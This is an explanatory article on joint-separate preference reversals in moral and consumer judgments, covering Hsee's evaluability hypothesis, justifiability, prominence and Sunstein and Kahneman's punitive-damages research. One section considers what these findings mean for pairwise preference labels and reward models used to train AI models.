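# Joint and separate evaluation of moral cases, and what it means for pairwise preference labels

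## Judging a case alone and judging it beside another

A juror hears one case and sets a penalty for it, while a hiring committee may compare several applications. Psychologists who study decisions call judging one case on its own *separate evaluation* and judging two or more cases shown together *joint evaluation*. Since the early 1990s, they have collected examples of *joint-separate reversals*, in which people value A above B when each person sees only one of them, but value B above A when they see both.

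Many of the early experiments concerned consumer goods, salaries and job candidates. Later ones asked people moral questions: how much a company should pay for a wrong, whether to kill one person to save several, and whom to help first. The subject also matters for artificial intelligence, because developers train AI models on human judgments of the models' responses, collecting some judgments one response at a time and others by comparing pairs.

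### The two dictionaries

An experiment in Christopher Hsee's *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996) shows the effect in a judgment that isn't moral. Hsee asked 116 students to imagine that they were music majors looking for a music dictionary in a used book store and planning to spend between $10 and $50. Both dictionaries dated from 1993. Dictionary A had 10,000 entries and was like new. Dictionary B had 20,000 entries and was like new except for a torn cover.

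Each student received one of three questionnaires at random, all of which asked how much the student would pay in dollars. One described both dictionaries and asked for a price for each. The other two described either Dictionary A or Dictionary B as the only music dictionary in the store.

Students who saw both dictionaries offered an average of $27 for B and $19 for A. Students who saw only one offered an average of $24 for A or $20 for B. (These averages come from Read the Sequences' *Evaluability (and Cheap Holiday Shopping)*, an essay that retells the experiment.) Because of its torn cover, B lost its lead when students couldn't see that A had half as many entries. Hsee's explanation is that most students don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect.

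How firm is the result? Hsee tested the shift between the two modes, which means comparing one price gap with another:

t = [(M_JA − M_JB) − (M_SA − M_SB)] / √(S²_J/N_J + S²_SA/N_SA + S²_SB/N_SB)

Here M is an average price, S² is a variance and N is a number of students. The subscript J marks the group that saw both dictionaries, and SA and SB mark the groups that saw only A or only B. With rounded averages, the numerator is (19 − 27) − (24 − 20), or −12, so the price difference between the books shifted by $12 between separate and joint evaluation. That shift is very unlikely to be due to chance (t = 4.56, p < .001), as is Dictionary B's $8 lead in joint evaluation (t = 7.11, p < .001). The evidence for Dictionary A's $4 lead in separate evaluation is weaker (t = 1.69, p = .1). If students who saw one book alone valued the two equally, a gap at least that large would turn up about one time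 in ten. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that seeing the books together changed the prices, but weaker evidence that A ranks above B when people see one book each.

Other experiments show the same unevenness, sometimes with the joint half as the weaker one. In another of Hsee's 1996 experiments, students set salaries for two programmers, one with better grades and one with more experience, and the joint half fell short of significance. Wong and Feldman (2025), in *Choice Bracketing revisited*, reran that experiment as part of a study of 896 Americans and count it among the six of their seven replications that supported the original finding. *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a SIPS conference talk, reported on repeats of experiments that Hsee published in 1998. The separate half held up in every repeat, and the joint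 half was again weaker.

Full reversals do occur, though. In an experiment in *The Closing-the-Gap Effect*, people rated how likely they were to buy candy from students trying to reach a sales goal. People who saw two students gave higher ratings to the one farther from the goal (5.90 against 4.73), while among people who saw only one student, ratings were higher when that student was closer to the goal (5.78 against 5.33). Both differences were statistically significant. A reversed ranking is a stronger finding than a shift between modes, and an experiment can establish a shift without a reversal.

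### Mode and response scale

In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) distinguish evaluation mode from response scale, a distinction they credit to Goldstein and Einhorn (1987). The *evaluation mode* is whether people see the cases separately or jointly. The *response scale* is the form of the answer, such as a rating, a dollar amount or a choice. If Hsee had asked the students who saw both dictionaries to pick one, and the others to name a price, a change of winner could have been caused by the presence of the second book or by the switch from pricing to picking.

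A change of scale can reverse a ranking even when the mode of evaluation stays the same. Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007), in *The affect heuristic*, describe an experiment with two bets, one offering 29 chances in 36 to win $2 and the other 7 chances in 36 to win $9. On a scale of attractiveness from 0 to 20, people gave the likely small win an average of 13.2 and the unlikely large win 7.5. When they priced the bets, the order reversed, with the likely small win at $1.25 and the unlikely large win at $2.11. The experimenters had told them that they would play whichever bet they rated or priced higher, so a higher rating and a higher price had the same practical effect. The proposed explanation is that a payoff in dollars translates easily into a price in dollars, while good odds translate easily into a rating of attractiveness.

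*Expression Theory and the measurement of apparently labile values* sets out a model in which a person's underlying preferences stay fixed and only their expression varies from one scale to another. Under this model, someone can choose bet A over bet B and still rate B as more attractive, without having changed their mind about the bets.

Other experiments change mode and scale at once. In one by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White (1992), which Hsee and colleagues treat as the original demonstration of a joint-separate reversal, people imagined a dispute with a neighbour over money. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbour $800; another gave each side $500. When people saw both settlements together, 75% chose the unequal one as more acceptable. When they rated settlements one at a time, 71% gave the equal one the higher rating. Because people chose in the joint condition and rated in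 the separate one, the change of scale may have contributed to the reversal.

| | Same mode | Different mode |
|---|---|---|
| **Same response scale** | No change: a plain repeat of the task | Hsee's dictionaries: a price each time, with one book or two in view |
| **Different response scale** | The bets in Slovic and colleagues: a rating against a price | The neighbours' dispute: a choice from a pair against a rating of one settlement |

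Many studies fall in the bottom right cell. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, point out that studies showing reversals between choosing and rating typically have people choose from pairs but rate options one by one. To separate the two effects, they showed pairs throughout. Each pair set a cancer treatment programme that saved more patients against one that saved fewer but spared them an unpleasant symptom. The programme that saved more was judged more ethical to fund in 57% of pairs when people chose and in 62% when they rated both. The difference was not significant, but the sample was only large enough to rule out a gap of more than about half a standard deviation.

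Despite that result, answers from another group in the same experiment suggest that the scale can matter even when the mode is fixed. These people saw pairs with one survival rate left blank, and filled in the figure that would make the two programmes equally ethical. Their answers favoured the programme that saved more in 85% of cases. Classic experiments on bets also suggest that scale matters. Many people choose a bet with good odds over one with a large prize, yet put a higher price on the bet with the large prize. People choose between two bets but price them one at a time, so the difference in mode could in principle explain this reversal. *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals* tested this explanation by making the bets easier to compare during pricing, and the reversals did not become rarer. Some changes of scale therefore matter a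 great deal and others very little, and an experiment that changes mode and scale together cannot show how much each contributed.

### What groups can show about individuals

In a *between-subjects* design, different people face different conditions, and the researcher compares groups. In a *within-subjects* design, the same people face every condition, and the researcher compares each person's answers. Hsee's experiment mixed the two. Each student in the joint group priced both books, while two other groups each saw and priced only one.

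The price gap is measured more precisely when the same students price both books. Dividing each gap by its t value gives its standard error, a measure of how far chance alone might move it. The standard error is roughly $1.10 for the gap in the joint group and $2.40 for the gap between the separate groups. Some students are more careful with money than others. A careful student who prices both books low does not distort the gap between them, but a separate group that happens to contain many careful students lowers the average price of whichever book it saw.

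The design also limits what the reversal can show about any one student. No student priced a dictionary alone and then priced the pair, so none could have contradicted themselves. Random assignment should make the groups alike, which supports conclusions about average prices. But it doesn't show that the typical student would have reversed their ranking, because averages can reverse even when every individual's ranking stays the same.

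Imagine three buyers. One would pay $13 more for the clean dictionary than for the large one when seeing each alone, but only $1 more when seeing them together. The other two would pay $2 more for the large dictionary in either mode. On average, the clean dictionary leads by $3 in separate evaluation ((13 − 2 − 2) / 3 = 3), and the large one leads by $1 in joint evaluation ((1 − 2 − 2) / 3 = −1). The average ranking reverses because the first buyer's preference is weaker in joint evaluation, even though each buyer prefers the same dictionary in both modes. A real shift in the averages does mean that the mode affected somebody's answers, but we can't tell from it whose answers changed or whether anyone's order of preference reversed.

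To find people who contradict themselves, a researcher has to question the same people twice, but someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it for the sake of consistency. For this reason, Lemli and Landy left at least 13 days between sessions in a follow-up that compared response scales within the same people. Memory also makes it harder to say when an evaluation is separate. Hsee and colleagues count it as separate when one person judges several options at different times, but they note that the person may think back to an earlier option and compare. For example, a home buyer who visits houses one by one still remembers the earlier houses. Hsee and colleagues call separate evaluation "pure" only when each person sees one option, and they treat the distinction between joint and separate evaluation as a continuum.

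### Two ways of asking people about an AI model's responses

Developers want language models, the AI programs behind chatbots, to favour answers that people find helpful and harmless, so they pay raters to judge sample responses. A rater may score a single response on a fixed scale, such as from 1 for harmless to 7 for very harmful, which produces an *absolute rating*. Alternatively, the rater may read two responses and mark the better one, which produces a *pairwise preference label*. If the rater is asked which response is less harmful, the label is a *harmlessness comparison*.

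Raters cannot read everything a model writes during training, so developers use the labels to train a second model, the *reward model*, which takes a request and a response and returns a number. The reward model learns to predict the score a rater would give if the labels are absolute ratings, or to give the preferred response in each pair the higher number if they are pairwise. The developers then have the language model answer many requests, score the answers with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The judgments of a limited group of raters therefore affect answers to requests that none of them saw.

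A pairwise label differs from an absolute rating in both of the ways the table separates. The rater sees two responses instead of one, and gives a choice instead of a score. A user might ask for help writing a letter to pressure an elderly aunt into changing her will. One response declines but gives a false reason. Another drafts a milder letter and adds a warning. Suppose that raters who see one response each score the lie as more harmful, but raters who see both mark the letter as more harmful. A reward model trained on the scores would then steer the language model away from the lie and towards the letter, and one trained on the comparisons would do the opposite.

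If such a disagreement appeared, the two sets of labels alone would not show whether mode or scale caused it. Separating the two would require another group of raters, who see both responses and score each from 1 to 7. Comparing their scores with the scores for single responses would isolate the effect of mode, and comparing them with the choices would isolate the effect of scale. The ratings of single responses would not be purely separate in practice, since a rater who scores hundreds of responses in a week will probably remember some of them. The question is whether the same raters apply the same moral standard in pairwise harmlessness comparisons as in absolute ratings.

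## Why the ranking changes: evaluability, justifiability and prominence

Psychologists have three main explanations for why people's rankings change. Evaluability concerns what people can judge without a comparison, justifiability concerns what they are willing to defend as a reason, and prominence concerns which consideration they think matters most. All three can fit the same reversal, but experimenters can distinguish them by changing what people know, which attribute varies or how people answer.

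### Attributes that are hard to judge alone

*Evaluability* is how easily someone can tell whether a value is good or bad without comparing it with another. Hsee and colleagues give the example of a traveller who knows what $50 is worth but not whether it is a good price for a hotel room in an unfamiliar country. Someone who knew the local prices could tell at once. Evaluability therefore depends both on the attribute and on whether the person knows its typical value, its best and worst values, or how its values are spread.

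To test this, Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate a university applicant called Jane from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good). Each student saw one score for Jane on an unfamiliar exam. Some were told nothing about other people's scores, some that the average was 1,250, and some that scores ranged from 1,100 to 1,400.

| What students knew | Jane scored 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
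|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other scores | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The best and worst scores | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students given no further information rated all four scores about the same. Those who knew the average rated scores above it higher than scores below it, but did not rate two scores on the same side significantly differently. Only students who knew the range gave each score a significantly different rating. An extra 300 exam points raised Jane's rating by 0.7 among students given no further information and by 5.3 among those who knew the range. Nobody in either group saw a second applicant, so background knowledge can partly substitute for a direct comparison.

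The *evaluability hypothesis* applies this idea to pairs in which one option is better on an attribute that is easy to judge in isolation and the other is better on an attribute that is hard to judge in isolation. People who see only one option judge it mostly by the easy attribute. When they see both, the second option gives them a reference point for the hard attribute, so they give that attribute more weight. The easy attribute gains less weight because they could already judge it. If the hard attribute gains enough, the ranking reverses.

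### The hypothesis as a weighted sum

Suppose people rate the blame that two factory managers deserve. Moss let 40 kilograms of solvent into a river and reported it at once. Reed let in 10 kilograms and lied to the inspector. Few people know whether 10 or 40 kilograms is a large spill, but nearly everyone can judge a lie. A simple model of their ratings is:

Blame_m = h_m × H + e_m × E

Here H is how bad the spill is and E is how bad the deceit is, each on a scale from 0 to 10. The weights h and e set how much each attribute affects the rating, and the subscript m marks the evaluation mode, separate (S) or joint (J). Let Moss have H = 8 and E = 0, and let Reed have H = 2 and E = 6.

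Suppose that in separate evaluation the spill has a weight of 0.2 and the lie has a weight of 0.4. Moss gets 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 and Reed gets 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 6 = 2.8, so Reed looks worse. In joint evaluation, people can see that Moss's spill was four times Reed's. If the weight of the spill rises to 0.5 and the weight of the lie stays at 0.4, Moss gets 4.0 and Reed gets 3.4, so Moss looks worse.

The general condition for a flip follows from the gap between the two ratings. Write ΔH for Moss's excess on the spill and ΔE for Reed's excess on deceit, both 6 here. Moss ranks as more blameworthy whenever h × ΔH is greater than e × ΔE. The ranking therefore reverses if

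h_S / e_S < ΔE / ΔH < h_J / e_J

In the example, 0.5 < 1 < 1.25. If Reed's spill were worse, with H = 4, the middle term would rise to 1.5 and the ranking would no longer flip. Reed would still lead in joint evaluation, but by 0.4 instead of 1.6.

The weights are a simplification. In the exam experiment, students who knew the average treated a 100-point difference as large when it crossed the average and as small when it didn't. A legal limit of 20 kilograms could have a similar effect here, since one spill would be above it and the other below. *How the evaluability bias shapes transformative decisions*, a philosophy paper on life-changing choices, stresses that people may care very much about a kind of value and still give it little weight because they find it hard to evaluate. So people who give Moss a mild rating may still care a great deal about rivers.

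### When to expect a reversal

The hypothesis predicts that if the ranking reverses, the option that is better on the hard-to-judge attribute should rank higher in joint evaluation, and the option that is better on the easy-to-judge attribute should rank higher in separate evaluation. (For judgments of blame, the same holds with "worse" in place of "better".) A reliable reversal in the opposite direction would count against the hypothesis. It also predicts no reversal when both attributes are equally easy or hard to judge, because comparing the options then gives neither attribute an advantage.

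Hsee tested both predictions with consumer goods. In one experiment, 98 students priced televisions with numerical ratings for clarity and warranty. Television A had 90 for clarity and 9 for warranty, and Television B had 40 and 18. When students knew only that higher numbers were better, A received higher prices in both joint and separate evaluation, though its lead in separate evaluation was not significant. Hsee then told the same students that the warranty figure was a number of months. That made the warranty easy to judge, and B now received higher prices in separate evaluation, reversing the joint ranking.

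In another experiment, 202 students evaluated two CD players, one with less sound distortion and the other with room for more discs. Most students did not know whether 0.01% distortion was good or bad. Hsee told some of them that most players ranged from 0.002% at best to 0.012% at worst, and the preference reversal disappeared in that group.

| What students knew | Mode | Player A: 0.003% distortion, 5 discs | Player B: 0.01% distortion, 20 discs |
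|---|---|---|---|
| No range for distortion | Joint | $228 | $204 |
| No range for distortion | Separate | $212 | $256 |
| Range for distortion | Joint | $222 | $186 |
| Range for distortion | Separate | $222 | $177 |

Telling students the range made little difference to what they would pay for Player A alone, but it lowered what they would pay for Player B alone by $79. Without the range, they had apparently offered more for B because they couldn't recognise its flaw. This is the best evidence for the evaluability hypothesis, because Hsee changed what people knew without changing the products. However, the study tested CD players, and people judging a lie or an injury may have other reasons to change their minds.

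Hsee and colleagues sort the known reversals into three classes. In the simplest, the options belong to the same category and involve a tradeoff between two clear attributes, as with the dictionaries and CD players. Lowenthal (1993) gives a political example with two hypothetical candidates, one with a misdemeanour conviction who would create 5,000 jobs and one with a clean record who would create 1,000. People voted for the convicted candidate when they saw both, but rated the clean one higher when they saw one at a time. The response scale therefore changed along with the evaluation mode.

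In another class of cases, one option is plainly better but has a visible flaw. Hsee (1998) asked people to price two sets of dinnerware, one with 24 intact pieces and the other with the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and nine broken ones. People who saw both sets offered more for the larger one, but among people who saw only one set, those shown the smaller set offered more. A 2023 replication of Hsee's experiments, listed on the research-tracking service Altmetric, has "mostly successful" in its title.

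In the remaining class, the two items belong to different categories. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade asked people about two problems, multiple myeloma (a cancer) among the elderly and cyanide fishing on coral reefs. People thought the fishing was more important when they saw only one problem, but thought the cancer was more important when they saw both. To explain this, Hsee and colleagues need a second theory, Kahneman and Miller's norm theory, in which people judge a thing against what is normal for its category. Cyanide fishing seems serious for an ecological problem, while this cancer seems minor for a threat to human health. People notice the difference between the categories only when they compare the two problems directly.

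With that addition the hypothesis applies widely. Sunstein's *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018) attributes many reversals in consumer behaviour, politics and law to evaluability. This breadth also makes it easy to decide after the fact that whichever attribute gained weight must have been the one that was hard to evaluate. Hsee's experiments avoid this problem by measuring or changing evaluability independently, but most studies of reversals assume which attribute is hard.

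Hsee and Zhang's *General Evaluability Theory* (2010) extends the idea beyond reversals. It explains when people respond to differences in something they care about, such as income or temperature, and when they mispredict that response. In this theory, how strongly people respond depends on whether they evaluate options jointly or separately, what they know about the range of values, and whether they have an inborn sense of what is good, as they do for warmth but not for the number of entries in a dictionary. Comparing options affects their response most when they lack both the knowledge and the inborn sense. Comparison can also lead people to overestimate how much a difference will matter later, an error called distinction bias.

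The theory helps explain why people can seem indifferent to the scale of a harm. Desvousges and colleagues (1992) asked people what they would pay to save birds from dying in oil ponds, and gave each person only one figure for the number of birds. The average offers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. *When Is More Better?* (2005) adds that people are also insensitive to scale because they often value things by feeling instead of by calculation.

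### What Hsee's test establishes

Hsee's *t* statistic, used above for the dictionaries, can show that the gap between two options changed with the mode, but not that the ranking reversed. A reversal also requires one option to lead reliably in joint evaluation and the other in separate evaluation. In each of Hsee's four experiments, one of these two leads missed the conventional threshold of p < .05. This was true for the dictionaries, the programmers, the televisions (p = .12 for B's lead in separate evaluation) and the CD players (p = .06 for A's lead in joint evaluation). All four results still point the same way, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the pattern.

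The test is also silent on which attribute changed weight. In the example of the two managers, Reed leads by 1.2 in separate evaluation. Three different changes in the weights would give Moss the same lead of 0.6 in joint evaluation:

| What changes in joint evaluation | Weight of spill | Weight of lie | Moss | Reed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The spill gains weight | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| The lie loses weight | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
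| The spill gains and the lie loses | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The numerator of Hsee's formula is 1.8 in every row. Moss's rating rises in one row and stays the same in another, but in practice the ratings don't settle the matter, because seeing two options together can raise or lower both ratings for other reasons. Hsee and colleagues mention experiments in which joint evaluation made low-quality products more attractive and high-quality ones less attractive without changing their order.

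The difference matters morally. If people give the spill more weight, they have learned something about the harm, but if they give the lie less weight, the comparison has made them more tolerant of dishonesty.

### One attribute at a time

Li and Hsee (2019), in *Beyond preference reversal*, deal with this problem by using options that differ in only one attribute, so there is nothing to trade off and no reversal can occur. They ask whether the difference between the two options affects people's judgments more in joint or in separate evaluation. In the weighted sum, the gap is then one weight multiplied by one difference, so a change in the gap shows a change in that weight.

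Li and Hsee argue that whether an attribute has more effect in joint or separate evaluation depends on its evaluability and its *justifiability*, which is whether people believe they should base their decision on it. For example, an employer may be unsure whether 100 programs is a lot for a programmer to have written, but would readily defend choosing someone who has written 200. The number of programs is hard to judge alone and easy to justify as a reason, so it should have more effect in joint evaluation. Membership of a minority that faces discrimination should have more effect in separate evaluation, because a prejudiced employer needs no comparison to react to it but would struggle to defend the reaction.

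Earlier research had tested the prediction about attributes like programming experience, but not the one about attributes like minority status. Li and Hsee ran four experiments, including one in a naturally occurring setting, and the results supported both predictions. One of the experiments varied evaluability and justifiability independently. This is especially useful because attributes that people hesitate to defend are often ones they notice at once, so an ordinary comparison of attributes would mix the effects of evaluability and justifiability.

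Comparing cases limits the influence of an attribute that people can't justify using, because the comparison makes that influence easier to notice. When two applicants differ only in ethnicity, an employer who rates one lower can't easily attribute the gap to anything else. An employer who sees only one applicant can give a slightly low rating without stating a reason, and may not notice that ethnicity affected it. Hsee had earlier proposed a similar idea called *elastic justification*, in which considerations that people can't defend influence them more when it is unclear what they ought to do.

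Later work by the same pair supports this reading. In three experiments summarised in Hsee's *Curriculum Vitae* (2022), people dealt with an advantaged and a disadvantaged person one after the other, such as a vendor quoting prices to an attractive customer and an unattractive one. The disadvantaged person got better treatment when they came second than when they came first, while the advantaged person got worse treatment. This effect occurred only when people saw the difference between the two as an unjustifiable basis for treatment. If the vendor were just keeping the second price close to the first, any difference between the customers should have produced it.

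A comparison restrains people less when they can justify the choice they already prefer. *A Model of Justification* (Ridout, 2020), an economic model, describes someone who has a true preference but feels obliged to choose an option that some justifiable preference would rank first. For example, an employer may be prejudiced against one of two applicants. If that applicant has more experience and the two are otherwise equal, no justifiable preference favours the rival. But if the rival has better grades, the employer can claim to care about grades and act on the prejudice anyway. Li and Hsee's pairs differ in one attribute, which removes this kind of excuse, but most real pairs differ in several.

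### Importance and the form of the answer

The third explanation, *prominence*, began as an account of response scales. Prominence is how far people agree that one attribute matters more than another. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic proposed in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988, reprinted 2012) that people give the more prominent attribute more weight when they choose between two options than when they match them by filling in a missing value to make the options equally good.

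One of their problems concerned two candidates for a job as a production engineer. Candidate A scored 86 for technical skill and 76 for human relations, while Candidate B scored 78 and 91. Most people chose A, who was better on the attribute that presumably matters more for an engineer. Others saw the same candidates with one score missing and filled in the score that would make the two equally good. If someone answered that A would need a technical score of 90 to match B, that implied a preference for B, because A actually scored 86. People's answers typically implied a preference for B.

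People see both candidates in both tasks, so evaluation mode can't explain the difference. It probably arises because someone choosing can pick the option that is better on the more important attribute, whereas someone matching has to work out how much of one attribute is worth how much of the other. In the weighted sum, h and e would depend on the response scale as well as the mode.

Some evidence goes against this account. In Lemli and Landy's experiment on cancer treatments, participants favoured the programme that saved more patients more often when matching than when choosing. If saving lives is the more prominent attribute, prominence predicts the opposite. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) raise a more basic objection. They found that their data on bets did not fit a change of weights, and proposed that people combine the same information by a different rule in each task. Under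 some conditions, people seemed to add the subjective values of the odds and the prize when they rated a bet's attractiveness, but to multiply them when they priced it. This can reverse the order of two bets without either attribute becoming more important. If one bet has values of 0.9 and 0.2 and another has 0.3 and 0.7, addition puts the first ahead (1.1 against 1.0), but multiplication puts the second ahead (0.18 against 0.21).

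Hsee considers whether prominence could also explain joint-separate reversals, using a broader version in which the prominent attribute has more weight in joint evaluation. This explanation fits the results for the dictionaries and the programmers, but not for the televisions or the CD players. Telling students the range of distortion removed the reversal, though it shouldn't have changed how much they thought sound quality mattered. Prominence may still contribute, especially where people choose in one mode and rate in the other.

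### Where the predictions differ

An experiment by Irwin, Slovic and colleagues (1993) fits several explanations, so it can't decide between them. When people chose between cleaner air in Denver and a video recorder, they overwhelmingly chose the air. When they considered one at a time, most would pay more for the recorder. Irwin and colleagues explained this by prominence, since clean air is the more important good. Hsee suggested elastic justification, because a video recorder is harder to defend. He and his co-authors later proposed that people judge each improvement against others of its kind, but noted that a direct choice may also make it feel selfish to pick the recorder.

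Changes to the case of Moss and Reed could do better:

| Change | Evaluability predicts | Justifiability predicts | Prominence predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell everyone that spills usually range from 5 to 50 kilograms | The reversal shrinks or disappears | Little change, since a spill and a lie are both fair grounds for blame | Little change, since neither becomes more important |
| Make the managers identical except that one has a foreign accent | Little difference between modes, since people notice an accent without a comparison | The accent affects blame more in separate evaluation | No clear prediction, since nothing competes with the accent |
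| Show both managers and have people choose the worse one instead of matching them | Little change, since both remain in view | No clear prediction | The more important attribute gains weight |

The explanations are compatible. When people switch from rating managers one at a time to choosing the worse of two, they simultaneously gain a reference point for the spill, have to settle on a defensible reason, and give a choice instead of a rating. *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects* separates some of these changes by testing helping decisions under separate evaluation, joint evaluation and forced choice.

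## Punitive damages: outrage measured against cases of the same kind

Moss and Reed, the two imaginary factory managers, both let solvent into a river, but courts have to punish very different kinds of wrongs. In the United States, a jury that finds a company liable may order it to pay *punitive damages*, a sum on top of compensation, meant to punish the company and deter others. The jury hears one case, and the rules bar lawyers from mentioning awards in other cases. A jury that punishes a fraud therefore never has to consider whether its award is larger than the one another jury gave for an injury to a child.

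From about 1995 to 2005, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and several colleagues studied how people set punitive damages. They concluded that people judge a wrong mainly against other wrongs of the same kind, and that these judgments change when people have to compare it with a wrong of a different kind.

### A large eagle and a small cabin

In *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (2001), Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues expect most people to say yes when asked whether an eagle is large and whether a cabin is small, even though a cabin is much bigger. The questions don't mention birds or buildings, but people still compare the eagle with other birds and the cabin with other buildings. Judging a case relative to others of its kind is called *category-bound normalization*. The idea comes from Kahneman and Miller's norm theory (1986), which also supplied the explanation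 for people's judgments of cyanide fishing and cancer.

People can judge a case against others of its kind even when the category has no obvious name. Suppose a six-year-old boy sets his pyjamas alight while playing with matches, burns much of his body, and needs weeks in hospital and months of physical therapy. Most people would readily call the harm very severe, though nobody has told them what to compare it with. Sunstein and colleagues suspect people think of other injuries from household accidents. By the same standard, people would rate the harm as less severe if an elderly woman slipped in the bath and sprained her ankle. In either case, they wouldn't think of a ruined reputation or a fall in the number of dolphins.

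With adjectives this does little harm, because listeners know the convention. The more ambitious claim is that anger and punishment also depend on the category. A dinner guest who pushes his plate away and mutters an insult about the hostess may provoke more indignation than an official whose misconduct does far more damage, because he is behaving terribly for a dinner guest. Anyone who compared the two directly would see that the anger was out of proportion. Sunstein and colleagues offer the dinner party only as a casual observation, and their experimental evidence comes from punitive damages.

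### Shared outrage and erratic awards

*Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997), the first large study, measured how far people agree about punishment when the cases are all of one kind. The 899 participants were recruited from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas. The oil company Exxon paid for the study, and the results were published in law and economics journals in 1998. Each participant read ten short cases in which a customer sued a company over a personal injury. The ten stories came in 28 versions, which varied the size of the company and, for four of the stories, the severity of the injury. In every case, participants were to assume that the customer had already received $200,000 in compensation.

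One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, from 0 to 6. Another rated how severely the company should be punished, also from 0 to 6. A third group set punitive damages in dollars.

Demographic groups agreed closely in their average punishment ratings. The researchers averaged the ratings for each version within groups, such as men, women, or people in one income band, and then correlated the averages of one group with those of another. The median correlation was .99. Women were a little harsher than men, by 0.37 points on the punishment scale, but the two sexes ranked the cases in almost the same order. These figures compare group averages, so they don't show the considerable disagreement between individuals.

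The researchers also tested how much the verdict against a company depended on which jury it got. They simulated juries by drawing 12 people at random for each case and taking their median answer as the verdict. They drew a new set of juries for the same cases and checked how well the two sets of verdicts matched.

| What the simulated juries decided | Correlation between two sets of juries |
|---|---|
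| Outrageousness, from 0 to 6 | .87 |
| Punishment, from 0 to 6 | .89 |
| Punitive damages in dollars | .42 |

The dollar awards were so erratic that they were a poor guide even to the amount people thought was right. The median award in the full sample correlated at .69 with the dollar awards of simulated juries and at .77 with their punishment ratings. A court that wanted to know how much the community thought a company should pay would do better to ask 12 people for a punishment rating and convert the answer to dollars, which cut the error by more than half for the typical case.

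Unlike real jurors, the simulated jurors didn't talk to each other. A later study put about 3,000 people into groups of six that had to reach a unanimous verdict. *The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024), a retrospective on the whole programme, reports that the median of the members' first opinions poorly predicted the group's decision. Groups that initially favoured a severe punishment became more severe, and those that favoured a mild one became milder. Dollar awards rose after deliberation. In a case about a man who nearly drowned because of a badly built yacht, the median individual proposed $450,000, while the median jury awarded $1 million. In 27% of cases, the jury's award matched or exceeded the highest sum that any member had favoured beforehand.

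So the simulated verdicts shouldn't be read as forecasts of real ones. Their main lesson still seems to hold, though, because mock juries that heard the same case sometimes gave awards that differed by a factor of 100 or more, even after deliberating.

### Two juries with the same ranking

People agree well about punishment but disagree widely about money because the rating scale has a top and a bottom, with a description at each end, while the dollar scale starts at zero and has no top. Nobody tells jurors what sum corresponds to a moderately bad case. Psychologists call this *scaling without a modulus*, a modulus being a reference point with an agreed number. If people rate the loudness of noises without one, one listener may give 200 to a noise that another gives 10. When they hear a louder noise, the first may say 500 and the second 25. Both think the new noise is two and a half times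 as loud, even though the first listener's numbers are 20 times the second's.

Sunstein and colleagues summarise the setting of an award in a formula:

Punishment in dollars = outrageousness of behaviour × severity of harm × translation factor

The first two terms multiplied together give *punitive intent*, or how strongly people want to punish. The translation factor is the number of dollars they attach to each unit of it. Sunstein and colleagues report that the formula predicted the average awards for the 28 versions quite accurately. (A small group of Princeton students supplied the severity ratings without knowing the details of how each injury had happened.)

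The variations in the 1997 study support separating the terms. When the injury was worse, people found the company's behaviour no more outrageous, but they wanted slightly more punishment, and the average award rose from about $728,000 to $1.17 million. When the company was larger, neither the outrage nor the punishment ratings changed significantly, yet the average award rose from about $526,000 to $1.01 million. People apparently thought it takes more money to hurt a bigger company, which is a reason to change only the translation factor.

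Suppose two juries agree on the first two terms. Both give Case A 5 for outrageousness and 4 for severity, for a punitive intent of 20, and both give Case B 4 and 4, for a punitive intent of 16. One jury assigns $50,000 to each unit of punitive intent, and the other assigns $312,500.

| | Case A (intent 20) | Case B (intent 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Jury using $50,000 per unit | $1,000,000 | $800,000 |
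| Jury using $312,500 per unit | $6,250,000 | $5,000,000 |

Either jury would punish A more if it heard both cases. But if the first jury hears only A and the second hears only B, the company in A pays $1 million and the company in B pays $5 million. The juries' moral judgments are identical, but their awards are in the wrong order, which is known as the *translation problem*.

Something like this may happen in real courts. *Punitive Damages* (2002), a book on experiments with more than 600 mock juries, cites two identical cases against the car maker BMW, tried in the same Alabama court before the same judge. One jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages and the other awarded none. The translation problem probably explains only part of the difference, since the second jury may not have wanted to punish the company at all.

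The difficulty of translating outrage into dollars comes from the response scale, so it should disappear when people give ratings instead. Category-bound normalization, in which people judge a case against others of its kind, depends on whether they evaluate cases separately or together. If it affects outrage itself, it should change both ratings and dollar awards.

### When a comparison should change the order

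Normalization can reverse a ranking, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose people could place every wrong on one scale of seriousness from 0 to 100. A case of physical injury rates 60, and the typical injury case 55. A fraud rates 40, and the typical financial case 25. When people see only one of the cases, they compare it with the typical case of its kind, so the fraud, at 15 points worse than normal, provokes more outrage than the injury, at 5 points worse. When people see both, they compare the two directly, and the injury provokes more outrage.

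Write x for the seriousness of a case and n for the norm of its category, with subscripts I for the injury and F for the fraud. If outrage depends on x − n in separate evaluation and on x alone in joint evaluation, the injury ranks lower in separate evaluation and higher in joint evaluation when

0 < x_I − x_F < n_I − n_F

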